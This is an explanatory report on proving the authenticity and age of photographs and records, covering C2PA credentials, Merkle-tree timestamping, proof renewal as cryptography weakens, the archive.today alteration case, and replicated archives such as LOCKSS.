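Very few pictures on the web carry credentials. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, runs Metawatch, a service that collects and checks images from websites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that Metawatch found credentials on 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) on 1 July 2026. The share was 0.09% in May, but the increase is only 11 more pictures from a larger sample, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

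Even that total of 15 pictures overstates the support for authentic news photography. OpenAI had signed six of them, IPTC itself four (all on its own website), Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any, although one of the pictures that Adobe signed could have a camera's credential as an ingredient. A credential therefore does not show that a picture is a photograph, and AI companies use the same standard to declare that a picture is synthetic.

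*The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, published by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, describes the beginning of a shift from products supporting credentials to people relying on them. That may be happening inside some newsrooms, but Metawatch provides no evidence of it on the open web.

Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 pictures of the street, 900 genuine and 100 fake. If only 2 of the genuine pictures carry credentials, in line with IPTC's figure, then 998 pictures have none, and 100 of those are fake. A missing credential then raises the chance that a picture is fake from 10% to 10.02%. If 810 of the genuine pictures carried credentials, only 190 pictures would have none, and a missing credential would raise the chance to 53%.

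A missing credential may one day be a reason to doubt a file, but this would also make honest people without one look suspicious, such as a resident with an old phone or a witness who recorded police violence with whatever device was to hand. C2PA advises readers to treat files with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". This is sensible if readers are equally cautious about everything else, but for now the advice would apply to almost every picture they see.

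Many pictures also lose their credentials before they reach the reader. C2PA acknowledges that social networks routinely remove or corrupt credentials when they resize pictures, and its security guidance offers no protection against complete removal. Goedecke reports that a picture sent as a Facebook message loses its credential by the time it is downloaded. That is one engineer's observation of one service, and platforms can change their systems at any time. The council could run a better test in an afternoon by uploading a signed picture to every service its residents use, downloading it and checking it with a validator. It would need to repeat the test each year.

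### Finding a lost credential

A hard binding can't help anyone find the credential for a resized copy of a picture, because even a slight change alters the picture's hash. C2PA's standard also allows a **soft binding**, a watermark or fingerprint that links a picture to a credential in an online store and can survive small changes.

A **watermark** here is an invisible pattern that software adds to a picture to carry an identification number. A validator reads the number and looks up the credential. Watermarks can survive a screenshot, but a skilled attacker can remove or forge them. Watermarking also alters the picture, so an archive that uses it should keep an unmarked master copy.

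A **fingerprint** is a short value that software computes from what a picture looks like, without adding anything to it. In a toy version, the software divides the photograph into four squares, with average brightness 200 and 180 in the top half and 60 and 40 in the bottom half. The software writes 1 for each square above the overall average of 120 and 0 for each square below it, which gives 1100. If a website brightens every square by 10, the average rises to 130 and the fingerprint stays 1100, although the hash changes completely. But any picture with a bright sky above a dark road would also give 1100. Real fingerprints use far more detail but can also match the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result.

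Young and colleagues studied how far these methods can make up for one another's weaknesses. They assumed that a company had created and signed a file in a secure online system, added a watermark and stored a fingerprint. They then listed what a validator might find after various attacks and errors. Of the 60 possible combinations of results, 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the company had signed.

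The combinations are not equally common, so this is not a success rate of one in three. According to the study, most files will end up in the worst category until more people use credentials. All 20 good combinations also require a matching hash, either in the credential still attached to the file or in a stored credential found through the watermark. A watermark can therefore make up for a lost credential if the picture is otherwise unchanged. If a social network has also resized the picture, the watermark can show where it probably came from but not that nobody has edited it.

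The study also found that high confidence isn't feasible when an ordinary offline camera adds the credential, because an attacker may be able to tamper with the device. It recommends cameras with a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that isolates the key and the signing process from the rest of the system. It also advises that public tools should generally show only high-confidence results and leave weaker clues to investigators. Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in its success, which makes the study's doubts about ordinary cameras more convincing.

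### What the security analysis found

The analysis by Golaszewski and colleagues is less favourable. Most of the researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. Using formal methods, they built a mathematical model of how the parts of the system communicate and searched it for ways an attacker could interfere. They also tested real cameras and validators. They judged the standard against the two security goals C2PA claims and three more that they consider essential.

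| Goal | Who set it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect tampering with the credential | C2PA | They may accept signatures from revoked keys |
| Validators detect changes to the protected parts of the file | C2PA | They may accept signatures from revoked keys |
| The camera and the validator agree on the timestamp | The researchers | An attacker can replace the timestamp |
| Validators agree with one another | The researchers | One accepts a file that another rejects |
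| Validators detect changes to any part of the file | The researchers | The standard lets some parts go unprotected |

The researchers did not break the hashes or the signatures, and they describe the underlying cryptography as battle-tested. C2PA's own two goals fail when an attacker has a revoked key and the validator doesn't check for revocation. If someone without a key edits a bus out of the photograph, validation will still detect the change.

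C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. Under the permitted method, a validator asks the issuer about a particular certificate, which could reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that downloading a list of all revoked certificates would be better for privacy, but the standard forbids it.

Their other findings could affect the photograph of the street. The data that the camera signs does not refer to the timestamp, so an attacker could replace the May 2027 timestamp with one from 2028. Making the picture look older would be harder, because an honest timestamp service gives only the current time. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves the location outside the protected part of the file, so an attacker could make a genuine traffic jam appear to be on a different street. When the researchers changed the location in one of the phone's pictures, a validator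 displayed the false location without a warning.

Credentials can also fail without an attack. A signed picture from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. One of the 15 pictures that Metawatch found also had an expired certificate, and another had changed after signing, probably because a website had recompressed it.

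C2PA answered some similar criticisms in September 2025, before this analysis came out. It defended its use of certificates as a practice more than 30 years old. It also explained that a signer can stop a credential from expiring by adding a trusted timestamp while the certificate is still valid, and it recommended storing evidence that the certificate had not been revoked at the time of signing. This answers the criticism about expiry well but the one about revocation less well, because C2PA only recommends the evidence, while the researchers want validators to be required to check for revocation.

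Golaszewski and colleagues say that Google's phone and version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. C2PA's deployment guidance came out 11 weeks after their analysis and does not discuss it.

The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. That is right if a C2PA credential is the only evidence. But an archive that also has the original file, a separately published hash and the photographer's account loses little by keeping the credential, as long as it doesn't present the credential as proof that the scene was real.

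### Whether credentials change what people believe

Even a perfectly secure credential would help the evaluator convince residents only if they understood it. A credential might lead them to doubt a deceptive picture, for example by showing that somebody had combined several images. But if the credential was incomplete or invalid, some residents might disbelieve an honest picture. People can easily confuse the credibility of the provenance data with the credibility of the picture.

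An expired credential could therefore be worse than none. If the newspaper's certificate expires in 2029 and nobody has added a timestamp, residents who check the photograph in 2032 may see a warning and conclude that the picture is fake.

The council could add credentials to the belief test it runs on its panel. It should show residents a staged photograph as well as an honest one, each with and without a working credential. Suppose the credential raises belief in the honest picture from 80% to 90%, and belief that the staged scene happened from 50% to 70%. A test with only the honest picture would make the credential look successful, even though it increased false belief more than true belief. Afterwards, the council should tell the panel which picture was staged.

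### Laws on marking AI output

Governments have mostly concerned themselves with marking what AI systems produce. Young and colleagues set out the main duties and dates as they stood in January 2026:

| Place | Main duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of generative AI must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | August 2026 |
| California | Providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-made media, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool | August 2026 |
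| China | Providers must mark AI-made content, and label it clearly if it could mislead the public | Already in force |

China also has more detailed labelling rules, in force since September 2025, which require a hidden label in the file's metadata. California was still amending its law in January, and the European Commission had proposed extra time for AI systems already on the market. Whether a product has to comply with the Californian or European rules in December 2026 therefore depends on their final text and on when the company released the product.

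None of these duties requires a newspaper to document a genuine photograph. California's law comes closest. From January 2027 it is due to make large platforms keep provenance data where technically feasible and show it to users. Cameras made for sale there from January 2028 must let users add such data.

Labelling AI output and documenting authentic records are different tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Even if every major AI company marked its pictures, an unmarked picture could still be fake, because a forger could use a model without a marking system or remove the mark. California's law calls for disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible, and Young and colleagues say that it isn't feasible. They also worry that platforms will meet the law by displaying ordinary metadata, such as the date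 a camera writes into a file, which anyone can edit.

### How libraries and archives are adapting the standard

Most of an archive's holdings are older than the standard, a problem camera makers don't have. The archive can still sign a photograph from 1985, but the signature is evidence only of what the archive held on the day it signed. The archive's catalogue and custody records have to account for the years before that.

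The Library of Congress started a working group on these questions in January 2025. Potter, Brador and Murray (2025), in *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity*, list some uses the group's members want to explore, such as letting an archive certify that an online copy is accurate and complete, or show that a record with some passages blacked out is otherwise authentic. Slides from the Library of Congress (2025) add the idea of putting credentials inside Broadcast WAVE files, a format for sound recordings.

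*Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026), the group's white paper, treats C2PA as an extension of archival practice, not a replacement for it. Archives already keep detailed histories of their files, but when someone copies a picture to another website, its history usually doesn't go with it. A C2PA credential could travel with the copy and record that the file is an access copy from a named archive, that the archive checked its integrity, and that staff used AI to process it under a documented policy.

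The white paper also describes drawbacks. Staff need training, and an archive that leaves credentials to an outside company may lose the ability to check or move them. Provenance data such as a name, time and location can help authenticate a photograph, but it could also put the photographer or the people in it in danger. Openness that seems reasonable today may look like a serious mistake in 20 years, so archives need people to decide what a credential should include. The paper recommends that archives do their own research, work together, press companies for open standards and publish their results.

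They say that public scepticism has not yet reached heritage collections, but they give no measurements.

Northwestern University Libraries is considering storing credentials in its own repository and linking them to digitised items, so that staff can update the credentials when an item changes. This avoids altering the files, but a reader would need to know what a credential used to contain, so the library should keep every earlier version.

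Some institutions may not need C2PA. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft from a group of American federal agencies, gives libraries, archives and museums six criteria for managing provenance data, each with four levels: plan, structure, standardize, and validate and verify. It suggests that institutions with no need for outside trust lists and signatures could expand their existing use of PREMIS, an established standard for recording what happens to files in an archive. One of its examples of good evidence is an archive deliberately altering a test file and confirming that its system detects the change. The city archive could run this test every year at almost no cost.

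The archive could also attach a credential to the panel's answers. The C2PA standard supports PDFs and common Office files, but a plain text file needs a separate credential stored beside it. If the council wants to publish the answers without residents' written reasons, the archive can sign the shortened file and list the full one as an ingredient. Readers would know that a longer version exists and who shortened it. The archive has to add a trusted timestamp before its signing certificate expires, or the credential may no longer be valid when the evaluator opens the file in 2032.

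## Proving when a record existed

A timestamp on the panel file helps the evaluator only if nobody could have added it later with a false date. The evaluator can't rely on the file's own date, because anyone can reset a computer's clock. Paper is harder to backdate because ink ages and an added page is easy to notice in a bound notebook with numbered pages.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to time-stamp a digital document*, looked for a way to date the data itself rather than the disk or tape that holds it. Their method had to stop people from backdating or postdating a document, even if the dating service colluded with them. They also wanted the service to work without seeing the document or keeping records.

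### Linking each document to the one before

In the linking scheme, a customer sends the service a hash of the document, and the service returns a certificate that also contains a hash from the previous customer's certificate. If the council is customer 501 on 1 February 2027, certificate 501 depends on certificate 500, and certificate 502 depends on certificate 501.

In 2032 an official bribes the service to swap in an altered panel file with the 2027 date. The service would have to replace certificate 501, which would change the hash in 502, then in 503, and so on through every certificate issued since. Other customers already hold those. Nor can the service issue a certificate dated next year, since it would need a hash from a certificate that doesn't exist yet. (The council could still wait a year before asking for one.)

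A dishonest timestamping service could invent a chain of certificates for a hundred imaginary customers and hope that the evaluator gives up before reaching a real one. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes a collusion attack on the 1991 scheme and concludes that secure algorithms do not guarantee a secure protocol. The evaluator therefore has to follow the chain until it reaches a certificate they trust for an independent reason.

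Haber and Stornetta's other scheme uses the document's hash to pick several customers at random, who each sign and date it. Suppose 1 in 100 customers would lie for money. The chance that five random witnesses would all lie is 1 in 10 billion, but a forger can get five new witnesses by adding a space to the document, and a computer can try 10 billion variations quite quickly. With 20 witnesses the chance is 1 in 10^40, so the forger would have to try too many variations.

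### How a Merkle tree works

Following a chain is slow if trustworthy certificates are far apart. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) reduced the work by combining many documents' hashes into one with a **Merkle tree**, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had already used for another purpose. The service hashes the documents, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing on the results until one value, the **root**, is left. It then needs to publish only the root.

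A toy version needs a simple way to combine two numbers. Multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits. If the hashes of eight records are the numbers in the top row, the tree looks like this:

| Level | Values, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Hashes of records 1 to 8 | 14, 52, 37, 81, 60, 25, 93, 48 |
| After combining pairs | 06, 78, 55, 15 |
| After combining again | 64, 70 |
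| Root | 82 |

Somebody who has record 3 can check it against the published root using three other values from the tree, called sibling hashes: 81 (on the right), 06 (on the left) and 70 (on the right).

1. The record's own hash is 37. Combining 37 and 81 gives 111 + 567 = 678, so keep 78.
2. Combining 06 and 78 gives 18 + 546 = 564, so keep 64.
3. Combining 64 and 70 gives 192 + 490 = 682, so keep 82, which matches the root.

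If somebody had altered record 3 and its hash had become 38, the same steps would give 81, 85 and 45, and the check would fail. The person checking doesn't need to see the other seven records, but does need to know which side each sibling hash goes on. A forger could easily beat this toy example because it has only 100 possible roots, but nobody knows a practical way to do the same with SHA-256.

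Each extra sibling hash in a proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Ten doublings give 1,024, so a proof for any one of the panel's 1,000 answers needs about ten hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 320 bytes long, plus ten left-or-right marks. With a million answers, each proof would need only 20 hashes.

With a single hash of the whole panel file, the council would have to reveal all 1,000 answers to prove what R-0417 answered. A hash tree lets it prove that one answer and keep the other 999 private, provided it takes one more precaution.

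### Why the council has to add random data

Short answers are easy to guess from their hashes. If the question is yes-or-no, anyone with the hash can hash both replies and see which one matches. The tree makes this worse, because the first sibling hash in R-0417's proof is the hash of another resident's answer, and R-0417 could work out that answer while checking their own.

The council can prevent this by adding a long random value, called a **salt**, to each answer before hashing it. A four-digit salt would leave a snooper only 20,000 combinations to try, which a computer could do in well under a second. A salt of 32 random bytes has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to guess. Every answer needs its own salt, because anyone who learned a shared one could work out all the answers.

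The council has to keep the salts with the confidential answers, because nobody can check an answer without its salt. If a resident later withdraws from the panel, the council can delete the answer and its salt. The remaining hash reveals nothing useful, and the other proofs still work. *RFC 4998* (Gondrom, 2007), an internet standard for long-term evidence, describes the same advantage of trees for archives that have to delete files.

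### Whom each method requires one to trust

The council still needs a trustworthy date on the root. The simplest way is to send the root to a **timestamp authority**, a service that adds the current time and signs both with its own key. The authority never sees the answers, but it could put a false date on anything, and so could a thief who copied its key.

A **transparency log** is a public list to which entries can be added but not secretly removed or changed. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued certificates. The log's operator keeps the entries in a growing Merkle tree and regularly signs the latest root. In the toy example, suppose the operator published the root 64 after four records and 82 after eight. An outsider who saved the 64 can ask for the value 70, combine the two and get 82. This proves that the first four records are still there, unchanged and in the same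 order. The operator could still show the evaluator one list and a journalist another, but the two would notice if they compared roots.

Bayer and colleagues suggested printing roots in newspaper advertisements, which would end up on library microfilm. The panel's root would fit in a very small advertisement. A forger would have to alter copies in many libraries to change it.

The council could also put the root on a blockchain. OpenTimestamps, for example, collects many people's hashes in a tree and records the root in Bitcoin, whose participants keep a shared list of payments in linked blocks. They compete to add each block by doing a lot of computation. To change an old block, a forger would have to redo the computation for that block and every later one, and overtake everybody extending the original chain. The time on a block can be wrong by an hour or two, which hardly matters for a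 panel that meets every few years.

| Method | What the evaluator has to trust |
|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | The authority's honesty, its clock and the security of its key |
| Linked certificates | That the chain reaches a certificate whose holder isn't part of the fraud |
| Random witnesses | That enough of the customers are honest |
| Transparency log | That outsiders save the roots, note when they received them, and compare them |
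| Newspaper | That libraries keep genuine copies |
| Blockchain | That no forger has controlled most of the computing power, and that true copies survive |

All six also depend on the hash function. Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, add that somebody has to keep certain hash values reliably available, as the libraries do for the newspaper. The council would benefit from using both an authority and a newspaper, because the authority gives an exact time and the newspaper lets the evaluator confirm the day without trusting the authority.

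### What the date proves

If the newspaper prints the root on 1 February 2027, the panel file existed by that day. The notice doesn't prove that the answers are true or that people gave them. It also doesn't prove that the file was written recently, since the council could have written it in 2020 and waited to publish the root.

To establish the earliest date a document could have been finished, Bayer and colleagues recommend including something unpredictable in it. The council could copy the lottery numbers drawn on 30 January into the panel file before hashing it. The finished file must then date from between the draw and the newspaper notice. This dates the finished file but not everything in it, because an official could have invented the answers in 2025 and added the lottery numbers just before hashing.

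A reader could easily mistake the date of a timestamp for the date a photograph was taken. Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* describes a project to protect the photojournalist Christopher Morris's pictures of the 1989 American invasion of Panama. The team scanned 131 colour slides, computed a SHA-256 hash for each scan, and used OpenTimestamps to anchor statements about the pictures in Bitcoin. The best-known picture, "Soldier Screaming", shows Sergeant Raymond Cabacar during a firefight on 22 December 1989.

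In a simplified example of one of these statements, the creation time is 06:14 on 22 December 1989. The statement is dated 3 November 2024, and its anchor is in Bitcoin block 868,241. The anchor is good evidence that somebody had stated by about November 2024 that the picture was from 1989, but not that the statement is true. If a forger had made a fake slide in 2023, scanned it and typed in the same creation time, the hash, the signature and the anchor would all have passed their checks.

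The evidence for 1989 comes from notes on the slides' plastic frames, contact sheets, passport stamps, press credentials and articles from *Time* magazine. The magazine is probably the most useful, at least for pictures it printed, because libraries have held copies since before anyone had a reason to forge them. Starling Lab links these items cryptographically, so nobody can detach a picture from its context unnoticed. This makes the collection much easier to check, but a forger could link a fake slide to a fake contact sheet in the same way. Starling Lab also shows users a traffic-light display for integrity, identity and time. Unless the light for time is clearly labelled "secured in 2024", many people will assume it confirms the date of the battle.

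The Global Authentic Memory Initiative, a German non-profit that wants to timestamp recordings of Holocaust testimony, argues that a timestamp from 2026 is much stronger evidence than one from 2030, because convincing fakes will be easier to make by then. An early date rules out every later tool, and timestamping is cheap, so archives have little reason to wait. But plenty of convincing fakes already exist in 2026, so even the earliest timestamp will need support from custody records. Manny Ahmed, the chief executive of OpenOrigins, makes a stronger claim, quoted by Starling Lab, that if nobody can prove a picture existed before AI became good at faking, nobody can ever prove it is real. This goes too far, since the film and the library copies would still be evidence.

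### Committing to several versions

Someone can use a genuine timestamp to support a fraud by timestamping several conflicting records and later revealing only the one that suits them. Suppose an official in 2027 doesn't know how the argument about the street will turn out. The official writes three panel files, with average support for the closure at 30, 40 and 50 out of 100, and timestamps all of them. In 2032 support is 60, and it would suit the official if opinion had barely moved. The official destroys the other two files and produces the one with 50, along with a valid proof that it existed in 2027.

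A hash does not reveal the record it commits to, so a forecaster could timestamp all 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions and later publish only the correct set. All 1,024 hashes would fit in a single Merkle tree, so the public would see only one root.

A public count of commitments helps if the council sets the rules in advance. It could announce that only commitments in a numbered public register will be accepted, and that each entry will give the panel round and the number of records in the tree. Bayer and colleagues recommend linking entries in sequence when their exact order matters, as in a laboratory notebook, and the register needs the same protection. If the register lists three entries for the January 2027 round and the council produces only one file, the evaluator should ask for the other two, though the explanation may be innocent, such as a corrected typing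 error.

The evaluator should also rebuild the tree from all 1,000 answers and salts and check that each resident's code appears once. Otherwise the same tree could contain a second version of the panel.

Counting can't catch an official who invents one false version and registers only that. Residents could catch this if the council sent each of them a receipt with their own answer, its salt and the ten hashes. If the official had altered 100 of the 1,000 answers, and 30 residents chosen at random compared their receipts with what they remembered saying that week, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one had an altered answer. If the official sent those 100 residents their real answers instead, their receipts wouldn't match the published root.

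### How proofs age

The council's proofs will weaken over time, because computers get faster and mathematicians find better attacks. AI is now speeding up the mathematics. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that in September an Anthropic researcher used the company's model and some idle processors to factor an 896-bit number of the kind that RSA signatures depend on. It was the second factoring record in 16 days.

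*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how, in November, Google DeepMind's AI agents worked with cryptographers and found cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys in 1024-bit RSA. These keys are about 309 digits long and are used in older systems. Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure against these attacks.

An archive should care about obsolete keys because it still holds signatures made with them. Suppose an authority signed timestamps with a 1024-bit key in 2005. Somebody who works out the secret key today can sign a statement that a new file existed in 2005. The authority's genuine timestamps from that year then become suspect too, because the forged ones look the same. Working out such a key is still expensive, so for now this is mostly a worry for documents that somebody would pay a lot to fake.

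In early December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to **post-quantum cryptography**, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the methods affected, but said that the American post-quantum standards were not among them. The technical chief of Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026).

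*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that the weakness is probably in 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of signature methods that includes Ed25519. Nobody has confirmed this. If he is right, the weakness affects the Panama archive, because Starling Lab signs its statements about the photographs with Ed25519. The anchors would survive, since they depend on hashes. Bitcoin's users also sign payments with elliptic curves, so thieves might be able to spend other people's coins, but they could not use the weakness to rewrite a block from 2024.

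The council can't solve this by choosing the right method once. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that the American standards agency will deprecate both RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, at every approved key size. If the council signs a record with either in 2027, the method will be deprecated by the time the evaluator checks the signature. The replacements can also weaken. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no working system used it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that an organisation's readiness now depends on being able to switch methods. This is even more true of an archive that expects to keep files for a century.

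### Renewing a timestamp before it fails

An archive can keep an old proof valid by timestamping it again with a newer method while the old method is still secure. Suppose the council signs the panel file in 2027, and the archive timestamps the file and signature together in 2029. In 2031 somebody learns to forge that kind of signature. The council's signature is still good evidence, because the timestamp proves it existed in 2029, when only somebody with the council's secret key could have made it.

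Timestamps can be renewed by the same method. The new timestamp has to cover both the document and the old certificate, using a hash function that still works. If the old hash function fails, a forger may be able to produce two files with the same hash, and the old certificate will fit both. Haber and Stornetta's 1991 proposal was slightly wrong because it renewed only the certificate, and Bayer and colleagues corrected it.

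RFC 4998 turns this into a routine with two kinds of renewal. Brandner and Hunter (2004), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an early draft of the standard, call one simple and the other complex. For the panel file, the history might look like this:

| Year | What has changed | What the archive does |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Nothing yet | Builds a SHA-256 tree and gets a timestamp signed with RSA |
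| 2029 | RSA is on its way out | Hashes the 2027 timestamp and gets a new one with a post-quantum signature |
| 2045 | SHA-256 is weakening | Hashes the panel file and its old timestamps with a new function, and timestamps the result |

The 2029 renewal is simple because the archive doesn't have to open the panel file, but the 2045 renewal is complex because the archive has to read every file again. Reading 500 terabytes at one gigabyte a second would take nearly six days, which is tolerable once in 20 years. In both cases, a tree lets one new timestamp cover the whole collection.

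An evaluator in 2050 would check the timestamps from newest to oldest. The 2045 timestamp shows that the file and the earlier timestamps existed while SHA-256 was still sound. The 2029 timestamp shows that the RSA timestamp existed before anyone could forge it, and the RSA timestamp gives the date in 2027. If the archive misses one renewal, later timestamps can't restore the proof of the 2027 date.

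The archive may not know when it is too late to renew its timestamps. Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries secret, which is sensible for security but makes it harder for archivists to judge when to renew. Suppose somebody secretly learns to forge a type of timestamp in March 2030, the archive renews in December, and the public finds out in 2031. The renewal will look as if it came in time, although a forger had nine months to add a false timestamp. The archive should renew years before any official deadline and use methods that are unlikely to fail together. The newspaper notice helps because it doesn't depend on a signature.

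### Whether procedures work better

InterPARES was sceptical about relying on technology of this kind. In 2001 Duranti reported that the best way to keep electronic records authentic was tight control over how people make and keep them, and that digital authentication had been found to hamper long-term preservation. Her paper gives no figures for the comparison, but the problem could arise when an archive converts a file to a new format, because a signature built into the file then fails. The archive then has to choose between a signed file that no software can open and a readable one with no valid signature.

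This objection is weaker against timestamps that an archive stores separately, because the archive can keep them with the old panel file after the conversion. RFC 4998, published six years after Duranti's paper, also deals with much of the ageing problem. A root printed in an old newspaper is outside the keeper's control, so it can reveal that somebody has altered the file even if every employee denies it.

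Duranti is still right that careful record-keeping should come before timestamps. If the council has careful interviewers, restricted access and a good change log, the evaluator has a fairly reliable record even without a timestamp, though with some doubt about later tampering. A timestamp without those controls would show exactly when the file existed, but its contents might be worthless.

Renewal also depends on somebody at the archive in 2029 knowing that the timestamp exists, which method it uses, and where the proofs and salts are. Without the salts, the evaluator can't rebuild the tree from even a perfect copy of the answers, and so can't check that copy against the root in the newspaper.

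## Keeping copies that no single keeper can change

A timestamp can reveal that somebody has changed a file, but to recover the original, the evaluator needs another copy held by somebody who had no part in the change. Wikipedia's editors faced this problem in February 2026, when they discovered that a web archive they had linked to nearly 700,000 times had altered some of its own pages.

### What happened at archive.today

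The website archive.today saves copies of web pages at users' request. Its operator is anonymous, and it has no connection with the Internet Archive, the American non-profit library that runs the Wayback Machine. In 2023 the blogger Jani Patokallio wrote a post about who the operator might be. In January 2026 archive.today began flooding Patokallio's blog with requests from its visitors' browsers, using code in the page that checks whether a visitor is human.

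Wikipedia's editors were already debating whether to keep linking to archive.today when evidence of altered pages emerged on 18 February. Mitchsavl's *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* reports that the site's operator had replaced one of their own aliases with Patokallio's name. This made it look as if Patokallio had written comments on somebody else's blog, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack*.

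The operator later changed the pages back, but Megalodon, an unrelated archive, had already saved altered versions on 19 and 20 February, and an editor posted links to archived copies in the discussion. Without such copies, anyone who checked archive.today afterwards would have seen nothing wrong. A Megalodon copy from 19 February is evidence only of what archive.today displayed that day. Showing that the name was false also requires the original post or an earlier copy of it.

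On 20 February the editors decided to remove the links. There were more than 695,000 of them on around 400,000 pages, according to heise's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. Mitchsavl later defended the decision by arguing that an operator willing to alter some pages could alter many more with an automated tool. Another editor objected that only one case was known, and that its circumstances were unusual. Mitchsavl has the better argument, because a reader who follows one of the links can't tell whether the page has been altered.

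After the decision, editors could replace a link with the original page if it was still online, a copy in another archive, or a source that needs no web archive, such as a printed book. But Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that 15% of the links, about 104,000, were irreplaceable.

### How independent keepers check one another

The council can avoid depending on one archive if five keepers hold the 2027 panel file: the city archive, a university library, the national library, the survey company and an archive abroad. The survey company should send the file directly to the other four. If it sent the file only to the city archive to pass on, any change the city archive made first would appear in the other three copies.

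The keepers then have to compare their copies regularly. LOCKSS, short for "Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", is a system from Stanford University that does this for libraries. Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, describe a design in which each library calls "opinion polls" on its own holdings. If the city archive called one on the panel file, it would go roughly like this:

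1. The city archive picks some of the other keepers at random and sends each of them a new random number.
2. Each keeper adds a random number of its own, hashes the two numbers together with its copy of the file, and sends back the result.
3. The city archive does the same calculation with its own copy and compares the results.
4. If nearly all of them match, the city archive does nothing until the next poll. If nearly all of them differ, it fetches a copy from one of the keepers that disagreed and checks that copy against the votes. If the vote is split, the software alerts the staff.

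Without the random numbers, a keeper could cheat by saving the original hash and repeating it for years after losing or altering the file.

CLOCKSS, an archive of scholarly publications that uses this software, has described a network of 12 machines, each of which checked a given set of files about every 100 days. Together, the machines therefore checked one of the 12 copies about every eight days. Five keepers on the same schedule would together check a copy every 20 days.

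The system deliberately repairs copies slowly. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* warns that software that quickly replaces damaged copies will be just as quick to replace good copies with corrupted ones. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* suggests that a library should assume its own copy is corrupt if, for example, 80% of the votes disagree with it. The city archive has only four other keepers, so all four would have to disagree with it. Even then, it should keep the rejected copy, because if the other four are wrong, that copy may be the only good one left.

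A unanimous vote shows only that the copies are the same. If an official altered the answers before the survey company sent them out, all five keepers would preserve the altered file.

### What five keepers are worth

Suppose each keeper has a 10% chance of being compromised by 2032, meaning that somebody alters or destroys its copy. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are compromised is:

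10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or about 0.9%

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three keepers out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. Going from one keeper to five cuts the risk from 10% to 0.9%.

Now add a 5% chance of a single event that compromises all five. The total risk becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%. Nearly all of it comes from the shared event, and extra keepers hardly help:

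| What goes wrong | Independent risks only | With a 5% shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five keepers compromised | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| At least five of nine keepers compromised | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| All five keepers compromised | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Halving the shared risk to 2.5% would lower the first figure to about 3.3%, which would help the council more than recruiting four more keepers.

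The last row matters because the council has printed a hash of the panel's answers in a newspaper. If the evaluator has that hash, one intact copy is enough, even if the other four keepers disagree with it. LOCKSS avoids relying on a central list of hashes because an attacker who changed the list could discredit every good copy. The newspaper notice doesn't have that weakness.

A shared event can also make the false copies agree. One thief who got into three archives could easily insert the same false answers in all of them, which three unrelated thieves would be unlikely to do.

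### What the keepers might have in common

Five keepers in five buildings may still depend on the same software supplier, and a single faulty update could damage every copy. They might all rent storage from one cloud company. If the national government funds four of them, one budget cut could close all four. If they are all in one country, one court could order them all to delete the file. LOCKSS also warns against giving the same staff administrative control over every copy.

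Maniatis and colleagues assumed in their analysis of LOCKSS that libraries would run several independently written versions of the software, so that one bug would not affect them all. A network can now mix versions 1 and 2, and version 2 is largely a rewrite. But both come from the same Stanford programme and use the same checking protocol, so a flaw in the protocol would affect both.

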